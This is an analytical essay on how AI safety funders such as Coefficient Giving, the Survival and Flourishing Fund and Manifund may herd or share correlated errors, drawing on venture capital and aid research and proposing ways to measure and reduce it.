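A lead funder investigates a project and commits first, and others then join, relying largely on its investigation. Start-up investors have done this for decades by forming *syndicates*, groups that invest in the same company, often with one lead investor who brings in the rest. Start-ups that raised venture capital over a recent 15-year period had three investors on average (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018, *Coordination Frictions in Venture Capital Syndicates*).

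One explanation for syndicates is that the lead investor wants a second opinion. Lerner (1994), in *The Syndication of Venture Capital Investments*, studied 271 biotechnology companies. In the first round of funding, when investors know least about a company, experienced investors mostly brought in partners as experienced as themselves, and they let in less experienced ones later. That fits the explanation, since a novice's opinion adds little, but experienced investors may also have been returning favours. Lerner also found that when experienced investors first joined in a later round, the company was usually already doing well. Other funders may therefore learn little new about a company from seeing an experienced investor join late.

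Brander, Amit and Antweiler (2002), in *Venture Capital Syndication*, worked out what should happen if lead investors brought in partners only for a second opinion. The lead would reject projects that look bad, fund the best ones alone, and ask a partner only about those in the middle. Suppose the lead thinks one project is 90% likely to succeed and another 55%. It funds the first alone and asks a partner who is right 70% of the time about the second. If the partner approves, the second project's chance of success rises to 74%, so the project with two backers is still less likely to succeed than the project with one.

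Shared investments should therefore do worse on average than solo ones. Brander and colleagues found that the shared ones did better in Canadian data, which suggests that the extra investors help run the company as well as choose it. So the success of syndicates is weak evidence that following a lead helps funders choose better grants.

Lead funders can also do harm when they leave. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain that if an early investor doesn't put money into the next round, new investors suspect it knows something bad, and a sound company can go bankrupt. The early investor may simply be a corporation whose priorities changed. The venture firm Founder Collective avoids this problem by investing only in the first round, so its absence from later ones isn't a bad sign. A foundation could do the same by announcing at the start that a grant is for one year and that it never renews such grants.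 This matters most for a funder as large as Coefficient, because everyone notices when it leaves.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A lead investor profits from its research by investing before others, but a lead donor pays for research that later donors use for free. Donors therefore gain by going last. Few funders will want to lead, so the same one or two will probably end up doing it every time.

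Rising prices also give investors some protection against copying each other. As more of them invest in a start-up, its shares become more expensive, and latecomers have to consider whether the shares are still worth buying. Donors face no such price increase, because a charity's research costs the twentieth donor no more than it cost the first, so they can keep copying each other until the charity has all the money it can use.

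Donors should find it easier than venture capitalists to get a second opinion. In venture capital, it is hard to check how carefully a partner studied a company, so the lead investor needs a partner who will invest and profit from being right. *Syndication among venture capitalists* (2002) points out that such partners are also potential competitors. A donor needn't worry about losing a good project to another funder, and would usually be glad if another funder took it on. But a second funder who earns nothing by being right may not study the project carefully.

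### Keeping advice from becoming one verdict

The easiest remedy for herding, which also suits grant panels, is to share facts first and have people write down their opinions before discussing them. An adviser can do the same by sending donors the facts a week before the recommendation. At a meeting, someone has to stop the most confident person from starting with a verdict.

Donors can also disclose who advised them. If a grantee's website lists ten donors, each marked "on Coefficient's advice", the next donor knows to count them as roughly one independent judgment. Some donors will refuse because they want privacy. Disclosure could also hurt policy groups, which seek a range of funders partly so that nobody can dismiss them as one donor's project. A critic could argue, with some justification, that ten donors who share an adviser aren't much of a range, so these groups have a reason to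 look for donors with other advisers.

For a large or risky grant, a donor can pay a second adviser to make the case against it. Longview already includes an opposing case in its reports, but the people writing it have decided to recommend the grant, so an outsider has less reason to soften the objections. The outsider should get the facts without the first adviser's conclusion. The donor shouldn't count the result as a vote against the grant, since a critic hired to object will always find something to object to.

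A second opinion is worth having only if it could change the decision. Suppose a good project gains 1 point, a bad one loses 2, and a project the first adviser approves is 70% likely to be good. Funding every project that adviser approves gains an average of 0.1 points per project (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2). If the donor funds only those that a second, independent adviser who is right 70% of the time also approves, the average across the same projects rises to 0.31 (0.49 × 1 − 0.09 × 2). But if a bad project loses only as much as a good one gains, the average is 0.4 either way, so the second opinion isn't worth a fee.

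The second adviser should know different people from the first. In a University of Kansas dissertation, Moser found that start-ups did much better when their investors came from different regions, but not when the investors were different types of organisation. The likely reason was access to separate business networks. This is evidence about how investors help companies rather than how they judge them, but it suggests that a foundation and a consultancy whose staff all know one another may be a poor pair of advisers.

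Rotating the lead sacrifices more accuracy than any other remedy. If the best of five funders is right 80% of the time and the other four 65%, taking equal turns lowers the lead's average accuracy from 80% to 68%. Funders would do better to divide the work by subject, with a biosecurity funder leading on biosecurity, or to rotate only among funders of similar ability. Each lead's blind spots then affect only some of the grants, and a researcher whom one lead dismissed can apply again when another takes over.

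## Separate budgets and grantmakers who can act alone

The surest way to keep grantmakers' judgments separate is to give each of them money they can spend without anyone else's agreement. These grantmakers can be large foundations, small donors, or individuals with a budget from someone else. But they may still copy one another, especially if agreeing with others earns them a larger budget.

### Two large funders or one twice the size

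New donors could double the size of Coefficient Giving or build a second foundation as big as Coefficient is today. In 2026, as the AI companies' money approached, people argued for a second foundation partly because when Coefficient turns a project down, often no other funder is large enough to take its place. Like the two advisers in the previous section, two foundations that judged separately would together back 91% of good projects instead of 70%, but also 51% of bad ones instead of 30%. Doubling the size of one foundation would leave the rates at 70% and 30%.

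People in separate organisations probably find it easier to disagree than two teams in one foundation would, because colleagues share a boss and a reputation. A second organisation also protects grantees if the first one fails, as the FTX Foundation did in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

AI safety funding is close to a *monopsony*, a market with only one buyer. Grantees plan their work around what Coefficient will think of it, and people who want to make large AI safety grants have few other places to work. A second large funder could attract people who don't share Coefficient's views, and a grantmaker whose idea Coefficient rejected could try it there.

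Staffing a second foundation would be hard, though, because Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. It would probably hire some of them from Coefficient, and they would bring Coefficient's habits. If those habits led it to copy the first foundation's verdict half the time, the two would together fund about 80% of good projects, and half the gain would disappear. Hiring from other fields would keep more of the gain, but the newcomers would make more mistakes at first.

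Two foundations would also read many of the same applications, and they would have less power to steer grantees. A single dominant funder can tell a lab to drop a risky project or lose its grant. If another foundation might replace the money, the lab can ignore the threat. That is bad if the funder is right about the risk and good if it is wrong.

While one organisation makes more than half of the field's grants, a second foundation seems worth having despite these drawbacks, provided that it recruits different people. Expanding a mid-sized funder would be quicker than starting a new one. The case for a third or fourth foundation is weaker, because each would need as many staff but do less to improve a rejected applicant's chances of getting funded elsewhere.

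### Small donors with their own theories

Small donors can do some things that large foundations can't. US law lets each person give a congressional candidate at most about $7,000 per election cycle, so even a campaign with rich supporters needs many donors. Organisations that test AI companies' models may also need money from people with no stake in those companies.

Small donors can also act on unusual theories of what will work. Someone who thinks trade unions and churches will shape AI policy may fund groups that technical grantmakers never consider. A small donor can also decide in a week, while large funders often take three to six months.

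Small donors do best by looking at projects the large funders haven't seen, and they need a good reason before backing one that those funders turned down. Suppose half of all projects are good and a small donor's own evidence is right 60% of the time. A project the donor likes has a 60% chance of being good if nobody else has assessed it. If a funder that is right 70% of the time has already rejected it, the chance is only 39% (odds of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28).

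Donors lose this advantage if they all give their money to the same few organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expects much of the new money to go by default to cautious regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes".

### How speculation grants work

A donor can also give individuals a budget and let them decide how to spend it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, or SFF, does this with speculation grants, which are fast grants that one person can make before a full round. In early 2025, SFF had about 40 *speculators*, typically with $400,000 each. Tallinn provided about $20 million in total.

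The fund explains the process with the example of a speculator who has a budget of $200,000:

1. She recommends $50,000 for an organisation called the Beta Institute. SFF pays it, and her budget falls to $150,000.
2. At the next round, the evaluators decide how much Beta should receive in total. If they settle on $120,000, Beta gets another $70,000. If they settle on $30,000, Beta keeps the $50,000 but gets nothing more.
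3. The software uses the evaluators' curves to value Beta's first $50,000 against the best dollar in the round. In the fund's example, the grant is worth $33,000 by that measure.
4. Tallinn chooses how much to spend on refilling speculators' budgets. If he chooses three times the measured value of all their grants, she gets $99,000 back and her budget rises to $249,000.

The speculator never receives any of this money herself. A larger budget only means that she can recommend more grants.

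Lightcone Commons has a simpler version for what it calls direct grantors. Suppose one of them gives a project $10,000 today. If the next round funds the project, the first $10,000 of that funding goes to the grantor's budget. If the round gives the project nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to spend. Lightcone Commons encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out very well, and to repay part of the cost of near misses.

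In both versions, the project gets money early and the grantor takes the risk that the round will reach a different decision. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, 82 of the 88 grants on the final list followed speculation grants. By the time the fund announced the results, speculators had directed $6.15 million of the $34.33 million it recommended.

Speculators had also given seven organisations a total of $590,000 more than the round recommended. For example, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $235,000, while the round recommended $85,000. These figures probably make the speculators' judgement look better than it was, because the list leaves out any project for which the round recommended nothing.

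Applications for the 2026 main round closed on April 22. Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May, at least four months before SFF published its recommendations on September 30. Manifund reports that SFF recommended $63.13 million in the round, more than twice the top of its estimate, after Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. The $8 million is about an eighth of the recommended total.

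Speculators also influence which applications the evaluators see, since a speculation grant guarantees an applicant a place in the round. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Just over half of the 2025 speculation grants on the final list were for $40,000 or less, and some may have been made more to get the applicant into the round than to meet an urgent need. An applicant has to convince only one speculator, which helps unusual projects. Lightcone Commons has dropped the requirement to have a speculation grant.

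### Whether repayment brings herding back

Repayment gives speculators a reason to guess what the evaluators will like. SFF acknowledges that a speculator who wants a bigger budget should choose projects that the next round will value highly. She can still back other projects, but her budget will shrink.

Money can shift towards the consensus even if nobody tries to please the evaluators. Imagine two speculators who start with $400,000 each and keep spending whatever they recover. One likes conventional projects and recovers 80% of what she spends, while the other likes strange ones and recovers 30%. The first will direct $2 million in total and the second about $570,000, even if the second chooses better projects.

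Some of that difference may be deserved. If the evaluators are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 66% of projects with a speculator who is right 90% of the time, and on 54% with one who is right 60% of the time. But a speculator who has learned the evaluators' tastes could agree with them on nearly every project, so repayment rewards predicting the evaluators' decisions much more than it rewards good judgment.

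The S-process reduces this problem because one keen evaluator can be enough to get a project funded. A speculator with unusual tastes needs to find only one evaluator who shares them, whereas under a majority vote she would have to predict what most evaluators think.

The two groups also overlap. Five of the nine evaluators SFF named in 2025 were on its public list of speculators. SFF excludes an evaluator's own numbers when it values that person's speculation grants, but evaluators who are also speculators can still grade one another's grants.

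SFF could weaken the incentive to guess what evaluators will think by refilling part of each budget regardless of their opinion. It could also ask different people to grade some of the grants two or three years later, once they can see what the projects achieved. Evaluators should draw their first curves before they learn which applicants a speculator has funded, and how generously. Otherwise an early grant may help persuade evaluators to approve of the project, and their approval would then refill the speculator's budget.

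### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund also gives budgets to individuals, whom it calls *regrantors*, but no later round has to approve their grants. Donors to a regrantor's budget can't veto the grants, because Manifund thinks that would take up everyone's time without improving the choices much. Manifund checks that each grant is legal and can refuse it, but expects to defer to the regrantor most of the time.

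By June 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Manifund mainly argues for regrantors on the grounds that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who was about to start applying for jobs. Joel Becker, a regrantor, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's research. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of one of Anthropic's Claude models.

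A grant like that depends on one person knowing about an opportunity, but such knowledge may be rarer than Manifund hopes. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* reports that only one of the regrantor's grants came from asking their network for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge they already had.

Regrantors who don't need approval can still follow one another. Between April 2025 and June 2026, at least two regrantors funded each of 12 of the 20 projects that received the most from regrantors. Four regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, in the same month. They may all have decided to do so independently, but we can't tell from the record.

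Four regrantors backed the research group Timaeus in 2023. Hubinger gave first, and Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money because of his grant and endorsement. Manifund presents this as a benefit of having a community of regrantors. It did get Timaeus more money, but a donor should not count these three grants as independent judgments.

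Manifund's measure of success also favours the consensus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won the $160 million grant from Coefficient. Manifund treats its early grants like shares in a start-up and calculates that they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its whole regranting budget to date. An early grant therefore scores well when Coefficient, the largest funder, later backs the recipient. If Manifund gives bigger budgets to regrantors whose grants score well, it will reward them for predicting Coefficient's decisions, much as SFF rewards speculators for predicting those of its evaluators.

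The pressure at Manifund is even weaker, because a regrantor can spend a whole budget on unpopular projects before anyone decides whether to renew it. For 2026, Manifund hopes to raise $5 million and give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Fixed starting budgets like these leave regrantors free to disagree, at least for the first year.

### Matching pledges and outside judgment

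A matching pledge gives outside donors a say, because the recipient gets the money only if someone else also contributes.

SFF offered 29 of these pledges in its 2025 round, worth $8.83 million. It wanted recipients to find more donors and depend less on any one of them. Each organisation chose its own matching rate. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3 for every outside dollar, so it needed $90,000 from others to claim its full $270,000. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, chose 25 cents per dollar and needed almost $2.9 million to claim $719,000. Outside donors would have to give about $15.4 million to release all 29 pledges in full.

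If an outside donor studies the project independently, the pledge works like a second approval. With the usual figures, SFF and one such donor would both approve 49% of good projects and 9% of bad ones. If the donor gives because SFF has already approved the project, those rates return to 70% and 30%.

Matching pledges encourage that kind of following because they make SFF's approval public and add money when other donors act on it. After the 2025 round, SFF (2025) also published a list of further funding recommendations for other donors. A donor who chose a project from that list and then triggered its matching pledge would be relying on the same evaluators twice.

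A low matching rate is a better test, because outside donors must give most of the money themselves. The donors' knowledge matters too. A virologist who gives to a biosecurity lab may have noticed something the evaluators missed, but a newcomer who gives on the last day because the matching funds are about to expire probably hasn't.

### Warnings and delays for risky projects

Giving many people their own budgets makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because the most optimistic of them can fund a harmful project. In the earlier example, each funder had a 16% chance of wrongly approving such a project. If 40 speculators considered it independently, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one would approve it.

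Repayment can add to the danger. A commenter on the EA Forum post announcing SFF's speculation grants pointed out that speculators may gain from reckless bets if a grant's value can't fall below zero. Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 10% chance of adding $1 million to a speculator's budget and a 90% chance of adding nothing. On average she gets back $100,000, even if the project is likely to do serious harm. SFF's description of the process mentions no negative values. Evaluators could remove this incentive by giving harmful grants a negative value, and SFF would reduce the speculator's budget by that amount.

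Giving every speculator a veto would stop more harmful projects, but it would also stop many good ones. Even if each of the 40 wrongly objected to only 2% of good projects, 55% of good projects would get at least one veto.

A warning and a short delay would be much less burdensome. A grantmaker who wants to fund a project that could do serious harm could write down the case for it, tell the other grantmakers and wait two weeks. Anyone who sees a danger would explain privately how the harm could happen, without rating the project as a whole. The grantmaker could then change the plan, drop it or go ahead. Ordinary grants would need no waiting period.

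Some of this already exists. SFF expects speculators to tell one another about their decisions, although it would be more useful for them to hear about a grant before SFF pays it. Lightcone Commons lets funders choose whether to review each direct grant themselves, have staff run through a checklist, or send the money immediately. A funder could use the checklist for every grant and review only the ones it flags.

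The delay has to come before payment, because money is hard to recover afterwards. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for a researcher over public statements it found objectionable, but it had already paid him a speculation grant.

A warning may not be enough for the few projects that could do severe or irreversible harm, so the grantor should need a second person's approval to fund them. Whoever handles the payments can also refuse to make them, as Survival and Flourishing Corp did in 2026 with some grants that SFF's evaluators had recommended. The company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in an update quoted by Manifund that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company could avoid some of that by publishing its grounds for refusal before applications open, so that grantors and applicants know which projects need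 extra approval.

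## How to tell whether funders' judgments are correlated

Fifty funders with separate budgets may still make the same mistakes. Public grant lists are enough for a rough check of whether their judgments are correlated. A good check also needs the scores evaluators gave before they talked to each other, and a record of how the projects turned out.

### What funders can measure

The overlap between two funders' portfolios is the easiest thing to measure. It is calculated by finding the percentage of each funder's budget that went to each project, taking the smaller percentage for each project, and adding these up. The total is 0% if the funders have no projects in common and 100% if they divide their budgets identically. High overlap isn't proof of herding, though, and funders with little overlap may still make the same mistakes.

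Scores from before any discussion are more useful, because nobody can have copied them. But a correlation between them can still come from both shared errors and real differences between projects. Suppose two evaluators' private scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the projects' true quality explains half the variation in each evaluator's scores, it accounts for the whole correlation and their errors are independent. If quality explains only a fifth, their errors have a correlation of (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.375. Under the formula for the effective number of judgments, ten such evaluators are equivalent to ten independent ones in the first case but only 2.3 in the second. To tell which case applies, funders need to know how the projects turned out.

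Funders can learn something sooner by comparing pairs of evaluators. If scores correlate at 0.6 between evaluators who trained together and at 0.4 between those who trained separately, the quality of the projects can't explain the gap, since everyone scored the same ones. The extra 0.2 probably comes from the training, which may have given the evaluators a shared blind spot or a shared skill.

Funders can also measure how far evaluators' scores move toward the others' average after a discussion. An evaluator who gave a project 3, heard that the others averaged 7, and changed the score to 6 has moved three-quarters of the way. The change is fine if a new fact caused it, so evaluators should write down the reason. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators publish their own initial and final inputs, so a researcher could study these shifts in past rounds if enough evaluators agreed to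 publish both.

It is harder to tell whether a first grant leads to later ones. Of the 86 organisations on the fund's 2025 list, 35 also appeared in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Those 35 averaged about $606,000 in 2025, compared with about $257,000 for the other 51. The earlier grants may have influenced the new evaluators, but the returning organisations may also be better or bigger.

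A fairer comparison would use applicants who only just got a grant and applicants who only just missed one. The two groups should be almost equally good, so if the winners later raise much more from other funders, the grant itself probably helped, either because it paid for better work or because other funders followed the first one. Money that arrives within a few months, before the project has produced anything, is more likely to come from funders who are following.

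### A measure of herding among investors

Economists have a standard measure of herding, which Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) introduced in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*. For one stock in one quarter, it is

H = |B / (B + S) − p| − AF

- B is the number of money managers who increased their holding of the stock, and S is the number who reduced it.
- p is the proportion of buyers across all stocks that quarter, so a quarter in which everyone is buying doesn't count as herding.
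- AF, the adjustment factor, is the average gap between B / (B + S) and p that chance alone would produce.

H can be calculated for grants as well as stocks. Suppose ten funders change their support for a project in a year when half of all changes are increases. If seven of the ten give more, the gap between their share and the overall share is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If each funder independently had a one-half chance of giving more, the gap would average 0.123, so H is 0.2 − 0.123 = 0.077. If five give more and five give less, the gap is zero and H is −0.123. Because H can vary this much by chance, one project's H means little, and researchers average it over many projects.

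Lakonishok and colleagues studied 341 managers, who ran 769 American pension funds between 1985 and 1989. The average H was 0.027. If half of all trades were purchases, that would mean 52.7% of the managers trading an average stock traded in the same direction. The researchers had expected more herding, since the managers competed for the same clients and the same firm evaluated them all.

Herding was stronger among small companies' stocks. H was 0.061 for the smallest fifth of stocks and 0.016 for the largest fifth. One possible reason is that there is less public information about small companies, so managers pay more attention to each other. There is also little public information about new AI safety groups, so funders may be most tempted to copy one another when an applicant has no track record.

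The measure can't distinguish between funders copying each other and funders reacting to the same news. It can also miss herding within groups that move in opposite directions. If every technical funder took up a project while every policy funder dropped it, H would be low even though each group had moved together. Funders should therefore calculate H for each group as well as for all funders combined.

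Donors also have more room to herd than investors. Investors can't all buy the same stock at once, because each buyer needs a seller, but every donor in a field can give to the same charity in the same year.

### Herding among foreign aid donors

*Herding in Aid Allocation* (Frot and Santiso, 2009) applies this measure to foreign aid. It uses records of up to 60 donors, mostly governments and international agencies, from 1960 to 2007. For each recipient country, it counts how many donors increased their aid and how many cut it.

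They left out humanitarian aid, food aid and debt relief, because donors often have good reasons to give these at the same time as each other. For example, after the December 2004 tsunami, the share of donors increasing aid to four badly hit countries rose from around half to about 80%.

The original measure is too low when there are few donors, so Frot and Santiso added a corrected version. The table gives both in percentage points, for all donors still active in 2007.

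| Period over which they compared aid | Original measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Three years | 3.4 | 11.2 |
| Five years | 4.4 | 12.9 |

They preferred the three-year figures because aid projects run for years and many yearly changes are tiny. A value of 11.2 means that if half of all changes are increases, about 61% of a typical country's donors move in the same direction. They found no significant herding among international agencies.

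Political events and natural disasters in the receiving countries explained little of the result. When a country became more authoritarian, the share of donors increasing aid fell by about six points. Natural disasters raised that share a little, and a move towards democracy made no clear difference. Controlling for all these events, along with wars, foreign interventions and newly independent states, lowered the three-year figure only from 11.2 to 10.6.

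The rest could be copying. Frot and Santiso quote a donor's agent from another study who said, "we know other foundations trust Organization X, so we went straight there". But donors may have had shared reasons that the data didn't capture, such as a new theory of development. The corrected measure depends on a simple model that may not suit aid, and Frot and Santiso did not test whether the herds chose the wrong countries.

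Someone could repeat the exercise with AI safety grants. With about ten sizeable funders, the original measure would probably miss most of the herding, so they would need the corrected one. Even the corrected measure would leave out some of the most important decisions, because it includes only changes to existing grants, and rejecting a new applicant doesn't change one.

### One round with three groups of evaluators

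The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is one of the few public records of several groups assessing the same applicants. The Main track had six evaluators, and the Freedom and Fairness tracks had three each. The fund recommended $34.33 million, of which $14.97 million came from the Main track, $13.99 million from Freedom and $1.8 million from Fairness. The other $3.58 million came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's estimates. The counts below leave it out because it isn't an independent judge.

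Of the 88 grants on the list, 33 had money from one track, 46 from two and 9 from all three. Counting organisations instead of grants lowers the one-track figure to 31 and leaves the other two unchanged.

Having two backers often meant little, because a single track supplied at least 90% of the tracks' money in 18 of the 55 grants with more than one. The table shows six grants, none of them funded by Fairness. Four are among the largest contrasts between Main and Freedom, and in the other two they gave similar amounts.

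| Organisation | Main | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 |
| PIBBSS, a research training group | $12,000 | $1,002,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $402,000 | $355,000 |

Main's and Freedom's portfolios overlapped by 32%. Fairness's portfolio overlapped by 10% with Main's and 7% with Freedom's. About two-thirds of Main's money therefore went to different places from Freedom's, even though the same donor funded both.

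The fund also marks grants that evaluators publicly disown. At least two evaluators disowned the grant to Ovelle Bio, which still received $667,000, mostly from Main. A committee that required unanimous agreement would not have made this grant.

The table can't prove that the funders' judgments are independent, though they look it, partly because it leaves out applicants who got nothing. Main backed 60 of the 88 grants, Freedom backed 71, and both backed 46. If the two had chosen at random from those 88, they would have shared about 48, so they seem to agree slightly less than chance. But the round had about 120 applications, and choosing at random from all of those would have produced only about 36 shared grants. In the full pool, then, Main and Freedom agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of roughly 0.36. Any study that uses only successful applicants can make funders look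 more independent than they are.

The evaluators also talked to one another and changed their estimates as the round went on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that evaluators crossed track boundaries so much that the distinction between tracks became less meaningful. In 2024, by contrast, 54 of the 77 grants supported by any track were supported by only one. Evaluators in different tracks may have agreed more in 2025 because they were reading more of the same applications.

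Tallinn also influenced the figures by deciding how much to trust each evaluator and making some final adjustments. If he had trusted one Freedom evaluator less, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have received far less money, even if nobody's opinion of it had changed.

A zero is even harder to interpret, because it can mean that a track disliked a project, never read the application, or thought others had already given enough. The Centre for the Governance of AI got nothing from Main and $7,000 from Freedom, but $431,000 from the simulated average, more than from any track. Some evaluators whose tracks gave it little may have liked it fairly well. Other evaluators may have had to stay out of a decision. Nate Soares, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's president, was on the Main track and presumably couldn't judge his own organisation, which may account for part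 of that gap.

Publishing each evaluator's first curve for every application, including rejected ones, would solve most of these problems. Codes could replace names, as long as each evaluator kept the same code throughout.

### Shared training, friends and beliefs

Evaluators who never see one another's scores may still reach similar judgments because they have read the same books and learned from the same people. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace much of the field to two organisations founded in the early 2000s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Many of its ideas developed on the forum LessWrong and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Critics have called the result a "near-monoculture".

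Their chapter describes one way this could lead to shared mistakes. Only a minority of people at the two founding institutes had a background in technical AI research, so some of their concepts might not fit real AI systems. If a concept is wrong, everyone who learned it may overrate the same projects. It may be a long time before events reveal the mistake, because some of the dangers they worry about lie in the future.

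New donors won't necessarily bring different ideas. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026). They may give through hundreds of separate accounts and still rely on a few theories about what matters.

A shared background has advantages. People who know the same literature can spot a weak proposal quickly, and they may agree because they have understood the same arguments. Funders can test whether this explains their agreement by including a few evaluators from other fields, such as people who test aircraft software or regulate medicines, and comparing their early scores with how projects turn out. Outsiders who catch failures that all the insiders missed are worth having on the panel, even if they are less accurate overall.

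### When evaluators use the same AI models

People who have nothing else in common can make correlated judgments if they rely on AI models. Some evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round already relied on AI summaries. Using different models may not help much, since Kohli found that nine models gave about as much evidence as two independent judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimated that its ten were equivalent to 3.5. Both studies used questions with known answers, so they don't show how strongly errors correlate when the models judge research proposals.

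Models also seem to be poor judges of AI safety proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models preferred the same proposal in a pair as experienced researchers did. In August, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model's result is hard to tell from guessing. Funders therefore have little reason to trust a model's judgment.

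The human figure also needs some care, because two steps in the study raise agreement. Baig and colleagues let the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and they kept only the judgments in which researchers felt strongly confident. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

A deeper problem with using such a test to choose an AI evaluator is that it measures agreement with the experts' preferences, because nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked. A model with a perfect score would repeat the experts' shared mistakes. If every fund then adopted that model, their judgments would become more alike while their test scores improved.

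Even an inaccurate AI model can do harm if everyone relies on it. Suppose five evaluators are each right 70% of the time and their majority is right 84% of the time. Now suppose each adopts the model's verdict on half of all projects, and the model is right 60% of the time.

| What the five evaluators do | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Judge separately without AI | 84% |
| Each follows a different model half the time, with independent errors | 76% |
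| All follow the same model half the time | 68% |

About half of the damage comes from following a weak judge, and the other half from everyone following the same one. Evaluators can still use AI to find a missing budget or check a calculation. They should save their own score before they open an AI verdict or summary, and record which model they used so that someone can later check whether people who used the same model made the same errors.

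### When donors' wealth depends on AI shares

Donors who hold shares in the same company gain and lose money together. Suppose ten donors each plan to give $10 million next year, and each has a 20% chance of having to halve that because their investments have fallen. If their investments are unrelated, there is less than a 1% chance that total giving drops below $75 million. If all ten hold the same shares, there is a 20% chance that total giving falls to $50 million.

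Even grantees who raised money from ten donors could lose half of it at once. Stan described independent scrutiny of advanced AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth. Donors can reduce this risk by selling some shares early, or by setting aside the money for a three-year grant when they promise it.

Their opinions may depend on the share price too. A campaign for strict limits on AI training could reduce the value of all these donors' holdings. They might honestly conclude it is a bad idea, but they would all have the same reason to look for faults in it. Averaging their scores wouldn't remove this bias, because it would push all the scores the same way.

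No study appears to have tested whether owning AI shares affects donors' judgments, but a test wouldn't be difficult. A researcher could ask donors with and without AI shares to score two sets of proposals, one that might hurt AI companies' profits and one that wouldn't. Suppose shareholders give the first set an average of 4 and the second 6, while the other donors give both 6. The two-point gap would suggest that ownership matters, but it wouldn't settle the question, since people who own AI shares often work at AI companies and may know something about the proposals that others don't.

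### A test that a grant round could run

A grant round could find out fairly cheaply how much its evaluators copy one another and how far they make the same mistakes anyway:

1. Each evaluator reads an application and saves a score with reasons, before seeing anyone else's opinion or an AI summary.
2. For each application, software randomly puts half of its evaluators in an open group and half in a closed group. Those in the open group see one another's first scores. Those in the closed group see nobody's. Both get the same facts, including any warning of fraud.
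3. Everyone saves a final score, and the round makes its grants in the usual way.
4. Two or three years later, judges who haven't seen any of the scores rate what each project achieved.

If six evaluators assess each application, each group has three. The software draws new groups for every application, so a particularly good evaluator will be in the open group for some projects and the closed group for others. The open group should see only its own members' scores. If its members also saw the closed group's scores, they would have six opinions to draw on instead of three, and the comparison would be unfair.

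The first scores show how strongly the evaluators' errors are correlated before anyone can copy, and the final scores show how much seeing other people's opinions adds to that correlation.

| Open group's final scores, compared with the closed group's | Likely explanation | What the round should do |
|---|---|---|
| Closer together, and the average is more accurate | Evaluators learn from one another | Show scores after everyone has saved a first one |
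| Closer together, but the average is no more accurate | Evaluators copy without learning | Keep scores hidden until the end |
| No closer together | Evaluators ignore one another's scores | Choose whichever is more convenient |

The organizers could tell within weeks whether the open group's scores had moved closer together, but measuring accuracy would take longer. Suppose the judges rate 100 projects, and the organizers count how often the open group's average was closer to the result than the other group's. Even if seeing scores made no difference, that count would usually fall between 40 and 60. With 400 projects, the proportion would usually fall between 45% and 55%, so the organizers would have to combine results from several rounds to detect a modest effect.

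Most rejected projects never happen, so it is hard to tell whether evaluators were wrong to reject them. The funders in the round could support a few applications chosen at random from those that narrowly missed the cutoff, and follow rejected applicants who found money elsewhere. Without these results, they could find out which bad projects the evaluators had overrated, but not which good ones the evaluators had all overlooked.

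Evaluators may also talk outside the software, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund allows. If people in the closed group hear the scores in these conversations, the two groups will look more alike and the test will underestimate copying. Organizers could ask evaluators not to discuss an application until they have saved their final score, and to report any conversation that happens anyway.

The final judges could share the evaluators' blind spots. If everyone in the field overrates a line of research, judges from that field will probably overrate its results too. At least some judges should come from outside the field, and the judges should rely where possible on things they can check, such as whether an AI company adopted a safety test or another laboratory reproduced a result.
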